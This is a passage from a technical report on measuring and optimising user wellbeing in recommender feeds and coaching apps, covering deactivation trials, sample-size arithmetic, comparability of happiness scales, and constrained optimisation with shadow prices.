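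Experiments in which people stop using a product give a rough idea of the size of its effect. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to the summary in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a paper on tools for self-control, 580 people stayed off Facebook for four weeks while 1,081 kept using it. Those who deactivated it spent more time offline, including with family and friends, and their subjective wellbeing rose.

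*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment, about twenty times larger, run in partnership with Meta. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the relevant platform. A randomly chosen 27% of each group received $150 for staying off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest received $25 for staying off it for only the first of those weeks, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account.

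Before and after deactivation, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers scored the answers from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all of the time"), reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, and combined all three into an index. The index improved by 0.060 SD in the Facebook group and 0.041 SD in the Instagram group. The Facebook result remained statistically significant after correction for the 61 outcomes the team had planned to examine. The correction raised the Instagram result's p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if deactivation had no effect) from 0.016 to 0.14, so that result was no longer significant.

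Both effects are small. Allcott and colleagues compare them with the 0.27 SD gain from the average psychological intervention in a large review, and with a 0.37 SD decline in a different index of young people's emotional state between 2008 and 2022. Phone data also showed that people spent most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all of the time they saved from Instagram, on other apps, so these are effects of switching to something else rather than of going without.

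The team also used the same people's data to estimate these effects with standard non-experimental methods. These estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. A company that only correlates use with wellbeing therefore cannot correct its figures by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

If five extra weeks without Facebook improve people's emotional state by 0.06 SD, reordering its posts will probably have a smaller effect, although a redesigned feed might have benefits that people get neither from the current feed nor from leaving Facebook. A company should still assume small effects when planning its tests.

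### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of alternative feeds. It used a browser extension to rearrange posts on Facebook, X and Reddit before users saw them, so it did not need the platforms' permission. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

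Two of the rankers promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth swapped in posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. The fifth added news from 95 outlets with a record of reliability.

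Across all five rankers, an index of polarisation, which compares feelings towards the two parties' supporters, fell by 0.027 SD. An index of user experience also fell, by 0.038 SD. It covered whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in user experience. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but more on X.

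The researchers measured wellbeing with the five WHO-5 statements and found no effect. Their estimate was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, for a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.03 SD. This is good evidence that the rankers, taken together, did not change wellbeing as much as leaving Facebook did in the 2020 experiment. They could still have helped or harmed people by half that amount. The uncertainty is greater for any single ranker. For example, the interval for the one that challenged stereotypes is about −0.04 to +0.07 SD.

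The result is weaker evidence about a feed built for wellbeing, because four of the rankers aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. According to the Challenge's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the designers had no real opportunity to test their rankers on users and revise them, which may be why people's experience got slightly worse.

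Participants also had little exposure to the new rankings. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on average. About half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total, so much of what they saw was probably beyond the extension's reach. Also, the final survey took place in January, about three to four months after most of the new rankings began.

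Of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and completed the first survey, only 3,739 completed the last. People in the treated and control groups were equally likely to answer the later surveys, which reduces the risk of serious bias. To recruit participants, the team had to contact over 250,000 people and spend more than $400,000. They also placed single questions in participants' feeds, at most once a week, but collected only about 1,600 to 2,700 answers to each, and these showed no significant effects. The organisers had partly anticipated this problem in *Dependent Variables*, their measurement plan, which notes that people will answer only so many questions.

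### How many users does a test need?

Suppose a company gives one group of users a new ranking and another the old one, and compares their average wellbeing. Let d be the true difference in SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

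| True effect (SD) | Comparable case | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Average psychological intervention | 215 |
| 0.060 | Five extra weeks off Facebook | 4,400 |
| 0.041 | Five extra weeks off Instagram | 9,300 |
| 0.03 | About the size of the Challenge's effect on polarisation | 17,400 |
| 0.01 | Difference between two similar rankings | 157,000 |

Trials of larger changes can use far fewer participants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), for example, describes an experiment on giving up AI chatbots that recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3 even if a fifth of them dropped out.

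An effect of 0.03 SD is hard to notice in any individual. If WHO-5 scores have an SD of 20 points, the effect is 0.6 points. The average would rise by that much if 15 in every 100 users moved up one step on one of the five statements. Across hundreds of millions of users, that could still be worthwhile.

A company can reduce the sample it needs by also surveying people before the experiment. If earlier and later scores correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier scores multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r at 0.6, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.03 SD falls from 17,400 to about 11,200 per group. If only one user in ten answers both surveys, the company has to invite about 112,000 people per group to get that many responses.

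A large platform can run a test of that size. A coaching app with 50,000 users, a tenth of whom answer, gets 2,500 responses per group and can reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 SD or more. That would be enough to find out whether the app works, provided it helps people at least a third as much as the average psychological intervention, but not whether a morning reminder is better than an evening one.

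### Comparing and personalising rankings

Optimisation involves many comparisons of that second kind. Testing a single change to each of the fifteen weights in X's formula against the current version would take sixteen groups and about 279,000 answers in total, if every change had an effect of 0.03 SD. This would not measure the effects of combining changes. Distinguishing a new ranking that improves wellbeing by 0.03 SD from one that improves it by 0.02 SD takes 157,000 answers per group. The Challenge's organisers acknowledge that they could not distinguish their own rankers statistically. A platform could reasonably use a full questionnaire to check a few major changes a year, but it would have to tune the formula day to day with faster signals such as item-level surveys.

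Personalisation is harder still. A company needs about 140,000 people to detect a 0.03 SD difference in a ranking's effect between two equal halves of its users, such as those under and over 40. That is four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of that size. Learning what suits one person from her own scores is impractical. If she answers every week and her scores vary from week to week only half as much as scores vary across the population, distinguishing two rankings that differ by 0.03 SD would take about 4,400 weeks, or 84 years, under each. Any product that claims to personalise for wellbeing must therefore be using data from people who seem similar, or relying on a quicker proxy.

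Participants at the workshop pointed out that what looks like a 1% change for everyone may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. If an average effect of 0.03 SD came entirely from a tenth of users who each gained 0.3 SD, a test on those users alone would need only about 175 people per group. But the company would have to identify them in advance. If it tested twenty subgroups afterwards, it should expect about one to appear significant at the 5% level by chance. In the deactivation experiment, the Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned those analyses and present them as exploratory.

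### What a null result means

A finding of "no significant effect" is more informative when the test is larger. If Facebook's survey of 100,000 people had groups of equal size, it could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD, so its null result is good evidence that the new ranking did little for the wellbeing of the individuals who received it. A null result from the coaching app, with 2,500 responses per group, would be compatible with a benefit as large as that of leaving Facebook. A company should report the confidence interval and decide before the test what size of effect it is willing to miss.

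Even a large trial with a precise null result may miss harms from social media. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) points out that most trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while everyone around them carries on. Critics of social media are concerned with what happened when nearly all teenagers joined and stayed for years. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks away. But the benefits of quitting might also fade as the novelty wears off, so a longer trial would not necessarily find a larger effect.

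A change in ranking raises the same difficulty. If a feed rewards cruelty and the company makes it gentler for one user, that user still goes to school with people whose feeds haven't changed, and the people who write posts have no reason to change what they write. Felton recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools, so that everyone in a social circle gets the same treatment. This greatly reduces statistical power, because pupils at the same school resemble one another and each extra pupil adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. With 1,000 pupils per school and a ρ of only 0.01, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 190 schools on each side, whereas 17 or 18 would supply enough pupils if the company could randomise them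 individually.

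## Can wellbeing scores be compared and added up across people?

An experiment on a feed compares the average scores of two groups, and an average counts every point equally. If one user rises from 3 to 4 out of 10 while another falls from 8 to 7, W doesn't change. This is correct only if the step from 3 to 4 represents as much wellbeing as the step from 7 to 8, and if each step represents the same amount of wellbeing for different people.

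Adding scores does not require people to use the scale identically. Suppose user i's score is

wᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is her actual wellbeing, cᵢ reflects how high or low she tends to answer, and bᵢ reflects how widely she spreads her answers. The difference between two policies for the same users is then

W(π₁) − W(π₂) = (1/n) Σ bᵢ[uᵢ(π₁) − uᵢ(π₂)]

The cᵢ terms cancel, so it doesn't matter if some people rate everything highly. But each gain or loss counts in proportion to bᵢ. To maximise average wellbeing, a company has to compare gains and losses across people, but it doesn't need to know who was better off to start with. To limit inequality in wellbeing levels, it would also need to know that.

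### Robbins and his critics

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can measure one person's happiness against another's. He thought that even for a single person, an observer can only rank situations. If a woman prefers a quiet evening to a party, and a party to working late, her choices don't show which preference is stronger. Economists who accepted this could call a change an improvement only if somebody gained and nobody lost. Almost any change to a feed with millions of users will leave somebody worse off, so on this view a company could hardly ever show that such a change was an improvement.

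Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to avoid comparing people's happiness. They counted a change as an improvement if the people who gained could compensate those who lost, even if they never did. In practice this means adding up what people would pay. A company that judged its feed this way would favour the tastes of richer users, who can pay more for the same benefit.

Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but he regarded them as value judgements, not science. Other economists tried to make the judgements more systematic. Kenneth Arrow discussed "extended sympathy", which means judging whether it is better to be one person in one situation or another person in a different one. A designer might judge, and most people would probably agree, that it is worse to be a bullied teenager on the current feed than an adult who finds a gentler feed slightly dull. This judgement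 only ranks the two positions, so it can help a company identify its worst-off users, but the company can't use it to work out how many bored adults would outweigh one bullied teenager.

Amartya Sen argued that the comparability of wellbeing across people comes in degrees. We can be confident that when Rome burned and Nero enjoyed himself, the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even without an exact exchange rate between his pleasure and their suffering. Sen's method of "partial comparability" allows a range of exchange rates and accepts a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

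Suppose that a point on one user's scale may be worth from half a point to two points on a common scale. A new ranking raises 90 users by one point each and lowers 10 users by two. In the worst case, the gains are worth 45 points and the losses 40, so the ranking is an improvement whatever each user's points are worth. If 80 users gain one point and 20 lose two, the raw scores show a net gain of 40, but the true total could be anywhere from −40 to +140. The company then can't tell whether the change helped. How often this happens depends on how differently people use the scale, which researchers can investigate.

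### Reversing a result by relabelling the scale

The steps on one person's scale may also differ in size. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this threatens most happiness research. Surveys collect answers in ordered categories, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". If the answers are ordinal, meaning they show only which category is higher, any set of numbers that keeps the order is as good as any other.

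Suppose half the users of feed A score 0 and the other half score 9, while everyone on feed B scores 4. Feed A has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. Replacing each score with its square root keeps the order of the answers but turns 9 into 3 and 4 into 2. Feed B then has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, although nobody has changed an answer. On the new scale, moving someone from an original score of 0 to 4 counts twice as much as moving them from 4 to 9. The new scale reflects a factual claim about how much wellbeing each answer represents, whereas giving priority to unhappy people is a moral choice.

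Some results hold however the scale is relabelled. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) give a simple test, which compares the share of each group that scores above each point on the scale. If one group's share is higher or equal at every point, no relabelling can give it the lower mean. In the example, more of feed B's users score above 0 (100% against 50%), but more of feed A's users score above 4 (50% against none), so a reversal is possible. If half of feed B's users scored 0 and half scored 4, feed A would have the higher mean under any labels.

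Changing the labels can therefore reverse a result when a change pushes people in different directions at different levels of happiness. Kaiser and Vendrik re-examine American data from 1973 to 2006, in which fewer people were "very happy" in richer years, but fewer were also "not too happy". With the usual labels of 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly as income per head rose. It would have risen if the gap between the bottom two labels were more than 2.11 times the gap between the top two, but no choice of labels made the rise statistically significant.

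Bond and Lang reach a stronger conclusion because they also allow people who choose the same response category to differ in happiness. They report that reasonable transformations of the scale reverse the standard results in nine areas of happiness research. They also report that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions are unlikely ever to hold.

### How uneven the steps are in practice

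An influential 2004 study by Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters found that treating life satisfaction scores as ordinal, instead of assuming equal steps between them, hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence that the steps are equal, although happiness researchers had considered the question settled. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that the standard ordinal method assumes normally distributed satisfaction, which in most applications comes close to assuming equal steps.

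A better reply is that the steps between scores only have to be close to equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that small departures from equal steps may make no practical difference. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested how even the steps are by asking people in the United States and Britain how they had used an 11-point life satisfaction scale. Participants dragged the numbers along a line until the gaps matched the differences they had in mind when answering. The researchers measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.17 after corrections for lack of effort. About 36% said they had intended equal steps.

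By this measure, the square root on a scale from 0 to 9 has an unevenness of 0.26, which is more than the average person's. However, slightly longer steps below 4 and slightly shorter ones above it would be enough to reverse the ranking of the two feeds, with an unevenness of only about 0.04. The ranking in this example is easily reversed because the two means are close and the two groups' scores are spread out so differently.

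Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how fragile published results are by reproducing 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling of the scale, but only about 25% could under relabellings no more uneven than people's average use of it. Of the estimates that papers based their conclusions on, almost none that were significant at the 5% level changed sign under such relabellings. But about 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance. The benefit of leaving Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment is in this range, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.016.

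The relative sizes of effects were sensitive to this assumption too. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, assuming equal steps between scores implied that it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the wellbeing lost through unemployment. With unevenness of up to 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A coaching app could therefore correctly estimate that help with finding a job and help with sleep both improve users' lives, but rank them in the wrong order.

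### Correcting for how people use the scale

Even if the steps on everyone's scale were equal, one person might answer 70 out of 100 where another who feels the same would answer 80. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently found that they don't. Some people answering on a 0-to-10 scale use only a few round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this, and that researchers who ignore it underestimate the value of extra income.

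Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these differences with "calibration questions", which should have the same true answer for everybody. Their sample was 3,358 online workers in the United States who passed quality checks. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 33 wellbeing questions and 18 calibration questions. Nine of the calibration questions were visual, such as how dark a grey circle was. For the other nine, people read a description of someone's situation, such as how well they could remember things, and rated it as if it were their own.

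If two people see the same circle and one answers 60 and the other 75, they are using the slider differently. The researchers found that a straight line describes such differences well, wᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, where c is the "shifter" and b is the "stretcher". Both varied substantially, and age, income and other personal characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher. A company therefore could not correct for scale use from its users' personal characteristics alone.

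About three-fifths of the variation appeared across different kinds of question. People who gave higher ratings to circles also tended to give slightly higher ratings to their own lives, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation between ratings of the described situations and ratings of their own lives was 0.39, but this may be too high because people probably filled in missing details from their own lives.

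Correcting for general scale use barely changed which characteristics were associated with life satisfaction, but it made more difference for anxiety. It affected estimates of inequality most. The corrected variance in wellbeing was less than half the raw variance, although only about a fifth of that reduction came from correcting for scale use. The rest came from removing random error in the answers.

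As a check, the team asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. A difference of one standard deviation in actual height went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the rating before correction and 0.85 after. The method removes some of the distortion, at least for height. But it may miss differences in how people use the scale that are specific to life satisfaction, and it doesn't guarantee that each step on the corrected scale represents the same amount of wellbeing.

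### Why a product may favour people who give extreme answers

Benjamin and colleagues show that people with larger stretchers, whose answers spread over more of the scale, carry more weight in an ordinary survey average. They would also carry more weight in software that learns from survey scores. Suppose a coaching app can offer one person an hour with a human coach, which would raise Ben's wellbeing by 8 points on a common scale or Ann's by 4. Ben keeps his answers near the middle and has a stretcher of 0.5, so the app would record a gain of 4 points for him. Ann uses most of the scale and has a stretcher of 1.5, so the app would record a gain of 6 points for her. It would give the hour to Ann, although Ben would benefit more.

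This bias disappears when the app only has to choose between two suggestions for Ann, because her stretcher multiplies both scores. It can return when the app uses a model trained on everyone's scores. Engineers often train such models to minimise the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Ann's stretcher is three times Ben's, so an equally large mistake about her wellbeing would add nine times as much to that total. The model would therefore learn more about what suits people like Ann.

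In the survey, people who spread their answers more widely across the scale (those with larger "stretchers") tended to have lower wellbeing after correction for scale use. If that holds for a product's users, the bias would give unhappy people some extra weight. But this would be accidental, and unhappy people who use only a narrow part of the scale wouldn't benefit.

Dividing each user's scores by their own standard deviation would correct for differences in how people use the scale only if everyone's life varied equally. A user with bipolar disorder may give answers from 5 to 95 because her life varies that much, and the adjustment would make her worst weeks look no worse than a contented neighbour's dull ones. Calibration questions avoid this problem in principle. But with only a few of them, each person's estimated stretcher is so noisy that dividing by it creates new errors, so Benjamin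 and colleagues correct averages and other group statistics instead of individual scores. A company could use their method to check the result of an experiment, but not yet to correct the data its software uses to learn about each user.

### Which comparisons survive

| Comparison | What it assumes | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| One user before and after a change | She uses the scale the same way both times | The product changes her standards |
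| Two randomly assigned groups | The product does not affect how people use the scale | It helps happy users and harms unhappy ones, or the reverse |
| Younger and older users | Both groups use the scale alike | One group tends to give higher answers |
| The size of two features' benefits | Steps are equal along the scale and across people | The features help people at different levels of wellbeing |

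Comparing a user's ratings over time cancels out her shifter if it stays fixed, and her stretcher affects only the size of the change. But people's scale use isn't entirely fixed. When Benjamin and colleagues resurveyed people, typically after seven weeks, about 89% of the variation in stretchers had persisted but only 55% of the variation in shifters. A product could also change its users' standards. Someone who sees many posts about other people's holidays might lower her rating because her idea of a good life has changed, even though she feels much the same from day to day.

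Random assignment balances these habits between groups, on average, unless the product alters them. The result can still give extra weight to people with large stretchers if the product affects them differently. Relabelling could reverse the sign of the result, though Kaiser and Lepinteur found this less often for trials, natural experiments and policy reforms than for personal characteristics. A company can apply Kaiser and Vendrik's test to its own data by checking whether the new ranking raises the share of users above every point on the scale. If it does, the company doesn't need to assume anything about the size of the steps to say that the ranking improved scores.

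### People outside the average

W covers only the product's users, but the product also affects other people. Suppose a coaching app persuades a father to run at six every morning. His wellbeing rises by 0.5 points, while his wife's falls by 0.7 because she now gets the children up alone. The app records a success because it measures only his wellbeing. A feed can also harm someone who has never opened it, by spreading a rumour about her or misinforming the people who vote on her children's school.

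Users who leave the product can distort W just as users who stop answering surveys can, so the company should keep counting everyone who was a user when the test began. To learn about families, the company would have to survey partners or whole households, with their consent.

Creators, who supply the posts, depend on the ranking for their audience and sometimes for their income. Including them in W would not necessarily protect them. If 100,000 readers each gained 0.01 points and 500 creators each lost a full point, the total would rise by 500 points. The creators' loss would be visible, but the company could not reliably confirm the readers' gain. On a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would need more than 600,000 answers in each group being compared to detect a gain that small.

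### How individual gains can add up to a collective loss

A product can also benefit each person who receives it and still leave everyone worse off. For example, a social network might offer ten friends a tool that makes their posts look more glamorous. Each friend who gets the tool gains 3 points from the extra admiration, but each of the other nine loses half a point by comparing their own life with that friend's posts. If all ten get the tool, each gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so everyone ends up 1.5 points worse off.

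If only one friend has the tool, she gains 3 points and the other nine lose a total of 4.5. If all ten have it, each gains 3 points from her own posts and loses 4.5 from the other nine people's, so each ends up 1.5 points worse off. No one would want to give it up alone, because she would lose the admiration and still see everyone else's posts.

An ordinary experiment would miss this. Suppose the company gives the tool to five of the ten friends. Each of the five gains 3 points from having it and loses 2 because the other four have it, for a net gain of 1. The remaining five each lose 2.5. The experiment therefore shows a benefit of 3.5 points, partly because the tool harms the comparison group. It would show the same difference if the company gave the tool to one friend or to nine.

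Effects on other people can also make a test understate the benefit of a change. If a gentler feed makes some users kinder, people in the comparison group receive kinder replies too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The remedy in both cases is to randomise whole social circles instead of individuals, as Felton recommends.

Coaching apps can cause the same problem through crowding. A quiet lakeside path may be an excellent suggestion for each of 50 test users but a poor one when the app sends 5,000 people there on the same day.

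### Measuring whole communities

Some effects of a product are easier to see in a community than in its members' own scores. A survey of a town could ask whether neighbours trust one another, whether people have someone to call in an emergency, and whether they know what the council is doing, and it could include residents who don't use the product. Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) proposes that companies identify the community a product affects, involve it in choosing a measure, make that measure a target for managers or for the software, and adapt as results come in. Its examples include a news recommender that exposes readers to more diverse views and a shopping recommender that considers the carbon footprint of purchases. Most of the harm from those emissions falls on people other than the shopper, so a survey of customers would capture little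 of it.

Measures of a community can change when individual wellbeing does not. The alternative feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly reduced polarisation but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. A company that looked only at its users' wellbeing scores would have had no reason to adopt them. It might have a reason if less polarisation eventually made politics work better for everybody, but a six-month survey of individuals could not show that.

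A company also needs a reason for using a community measure. If trust between neighbours matters because it makes their lives better, adding it to W may count some of the same benefit twice. Trust is then more useful as an early sign of effects that personal surveys miss. A measure of local solidarity can also rise because residents have united against newcomers, so the company would need to ask the newcomers too.

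## How does a system maximise wellbeing while keeping within limits?

A company with three coaches can check each one against its limits and pick the best of those that pass. A real product has too many possible policies to check individually, and the company can also mix policies by giving different versions to different users. The usual method for such problems assigns a penalty to each limit and looks for the policy with the highest score after subtracting the penalties.

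Suppose a coaching app has three programmes. The light one sends an occasional suggestion, the tailored one plans each week around the user's habits, and the strict one sets a daily timetable and locks the phone at night. All the figures are invented.

| | Light | Tailored | Strict | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing gain (SD) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | None: maximise |
| Enjoyment (out of 10) | 7 | 6 | 4 | At least 6 |
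| Control (0 to 1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | At least 0.75 |
| Gap in gains between healthy and chronically ill users (SD) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | At most 0.06 |

Everyone on the same programme has the same enjoyment and control scores, and the company can assign any share of users to each programme by lottery. A mix of programmes scores the average of their scores on every measure, weighted by the share of users on each. Real gaps between groups would not average this way, because they depend on who gets which programme.

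Without limits, the company would put everyone on the strict programme, for a gain of 0.30. Within the limits, its best option is to put 40% of users on the light programme, 40% on tailored and 20% on strict. The gain is then 0.18, with average enjoyment at exactly 6, the gap at exactly 0.06 and control at 0.78.

### Putting a price on each limit

To find this mix, the company adds the limits to the objective:

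L(π) = W(π) + λ_P [P(π) − 6] + λ_A [A(π) − 0.75] + λ_Q [0.06 − Q(π)]

Each bracket is positive if the policy has room to spare and negative if it breaks the limit. The λs are weights of zero or more, so spare room raises L and a shortfall lowers it. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call L the Lagrangian and the λs Lagrange multipliers.

The company picks a set of prices and finds the policy with the highest L. If a policy meets every limit, none of its brackets is negative, so its L is at least as high as its W. The highest L at any set of prices is therefore an upper bound on the wellbeing the company can achieve within its limits. The company then looks for the prices that make this bound lowest. In the example, the price of control stays at zero.

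| Price of enjoyment | Price of the gap | L, light | L, tailored | L, strict | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The last row proves that no mix within the limits can gain more than 0.18. The 40/40/20 mix gains 0.18, so it is the best available. When a company can mix its policies freely and at least one mix meets the limits, the lowest bound equals the best attainable result. If the company has to choose one programme for everybody, the lowest bound may be higher than anything it can reach.

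### Shadow prices

The last row gives each limit's shadow price, which is how much the best attainable wellbeing would rise if the company loosened that limit by one unit. Raising the enjoyment floor lowers wellbeing by 0.06 SD per point, so a floor of 6.1 would reduce the gain by 0.006. Allowing a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.06 would add 0.005 to the gain and change the best mix to 30/55/15. The control limit has a shadow price of zero because the best mix already has more control than the limit requires.

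These figures let the people who set the thresholds debate specific trade-offs, such as whether a point of enjoyment is worth 0.06 SD of wellbeing, but they hold only for small changes. According to Boyd and Vandenberghe, tightening a limit lowers wellbeing by at least as much as its figure implies, and loosening it raises wellbeing by at most that much. Raising the enjoyment floor from 6 to 7 would lower wellbeing by 0.08 SD, because the app stops using the strict programme at 6.5 and any further increase requires moving people from the tailored programme to the light one. Abolishing the floor would add only about 0.013 SD, because the app would use the strict programme more and soon reach the control limit. A company therefore shouldn't delete a limit just because its figure is zero.

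### Limits or weights?

Even if the company knows the right prices, using them as fixed weights in the scoring formula fails in the example, because no set of weights makes the 40/40/20 mix the only top scorer. At weights of 0.06 and 0.5, all three programmes score the same, so the mix scores no higher than the strict programme for everyone. If the company sets the weight on enjoyment slightly too low, at 0.05, the strict programme scores highest, and at 0.07 the light programme does.

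*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at the midpoint between them. It can do this by tossing a coin at every step. With fixed weights on the three places, it either stays in one region forever or spends as much time as possible at the midpoint, ignoring both requirements. If the weights are equal, every possible behaviour scores the same.

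*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a constrained problem can be solved by combining its goals into a single reward with the right weights. This can fail because a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a problem with limits may require some. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places problems with limits in a wider class of goals that no fixed reward function can express.

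Weights and limits give the same policy when only one policy scores highest under the correct weights. In the earlier choice between a strict, a firm and a gentle coach, with an autonomy floor of 6, the firm coach scored 7.1 for wellbeing, and no weight on autonomy makes it the single best choice. If it had scored 7.2, any weight between 0.08 and 0.16 would have selected it, and so would the floor if the company had to choose one coach for everybody. The two methods also agree when every limit is slack, because the correct weights are then zero. *ReLOAD* notes that they nearly agree when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest possible value.

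Differences between users make ties rarer. With the weights above, the strict programme would score 0.30 for someone whose enjoyment of it would be 6 out of 10, and 0.06 for someone whose enjoyment would be 2. A formula with the right weights could then assign most users to a programme without a lottery, though the weights would be right only for the current users and software.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking system that YouTube has launched on its watch, home and Shorts pages. The system maximises a measure of long-term satisfaction with videos while keeping several secondary objectives above minimum levels. With fixed weights, one change to the model's architecture shifted a secondary objective by 13.15%. After the engineers made the system recalculate its weights during training, the same change shifted it by only 1.46%. This is one example,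 chosen by the system's own designers, but it suggests that limits can make a large feed much more stable.

The system enforces its limits indirectly. It shows a few randomly chosen videos at the top of the list, then requires its ranking scores to correlate sufficiently with each secondary objective on those videos. A wellbeing product would probably also have to enforce its limits through a substitute that is quick to calculate. Doing this for three limits would be harder than for one. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) criticises an earlier approach for handling only one constraint and scaling badly to several. Objectives in this field also often differ considerably from wellbeing. In the live test described in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), the main goal was watch time.

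### Effects that build up over time

The example treats each programme's effects as fixed, but what an app suggests today can change how its user responds next month. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) illustrates this with two kinds of content. "Chocolate" appeals immediately but reduces long-run engagement, while "Kale" is less attractive but increases it. A hidden number between 0 and 1 represents the user's overall satisfaction.

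Suppose satisfaction, s, starts at 0.5. Each day of Chocolate moves it a tenth of the way towards 0, and each day of Kale moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. Chocolate keeps the user on the feed for 12 × s minutes a day and Kale for 8 × s, so software that looks only one day ahead would always choose Chocolate. But from the fourth day onwards, a user who sees only Kale spends longer on the feed than one who sees only Chocolate. After a month, the Kale user spends nearly eight minutes a day on it and the Chocolate user about fifteen seconds.

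To plan for such effects, engineers use a Markov decision process. It consists of the states a user can be in, the actions the software can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. In a coaching app, the state might include how tired the user is and how much she trusts the app, and the actions would include staying silent. A constrained Markov decision process adds further rewards, each with a minimum total:

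maximise E[Σ γᵗ r₀(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ θᵢ for each limit i

Here r₀ is wellbeing, the other rewards are quantities such as enjoyment and control, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Choosing it deserves as much care as choosing the limits. With a daily γ of 0.9, a benefit that arrives after 60 days counts for 0.2% of its value, so the app would favour short-term rewards almost as much as before. With a γ of 0.99, the same benefit counts for 55%.

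The rewards also have to cover what happens after the user leaves. Wu and colleagues tested a version of YouTube's system that assigned no value to leaving a page of recommendations. Satisfaction from the page itself rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across the platform fell by 0.46%, because people who left often found something better elsewhere on the site or came back later. The effect could be much larger for a coaching app, because on many evenings the best result is for the user to put the phone down and go to sleep.

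The company doesn't know the right prices in advance, but it can adjust them as results arrive. For enjoyment, the rule that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues analyse is

new price = max(0, old price − step size × [measured enjoyment − floor])

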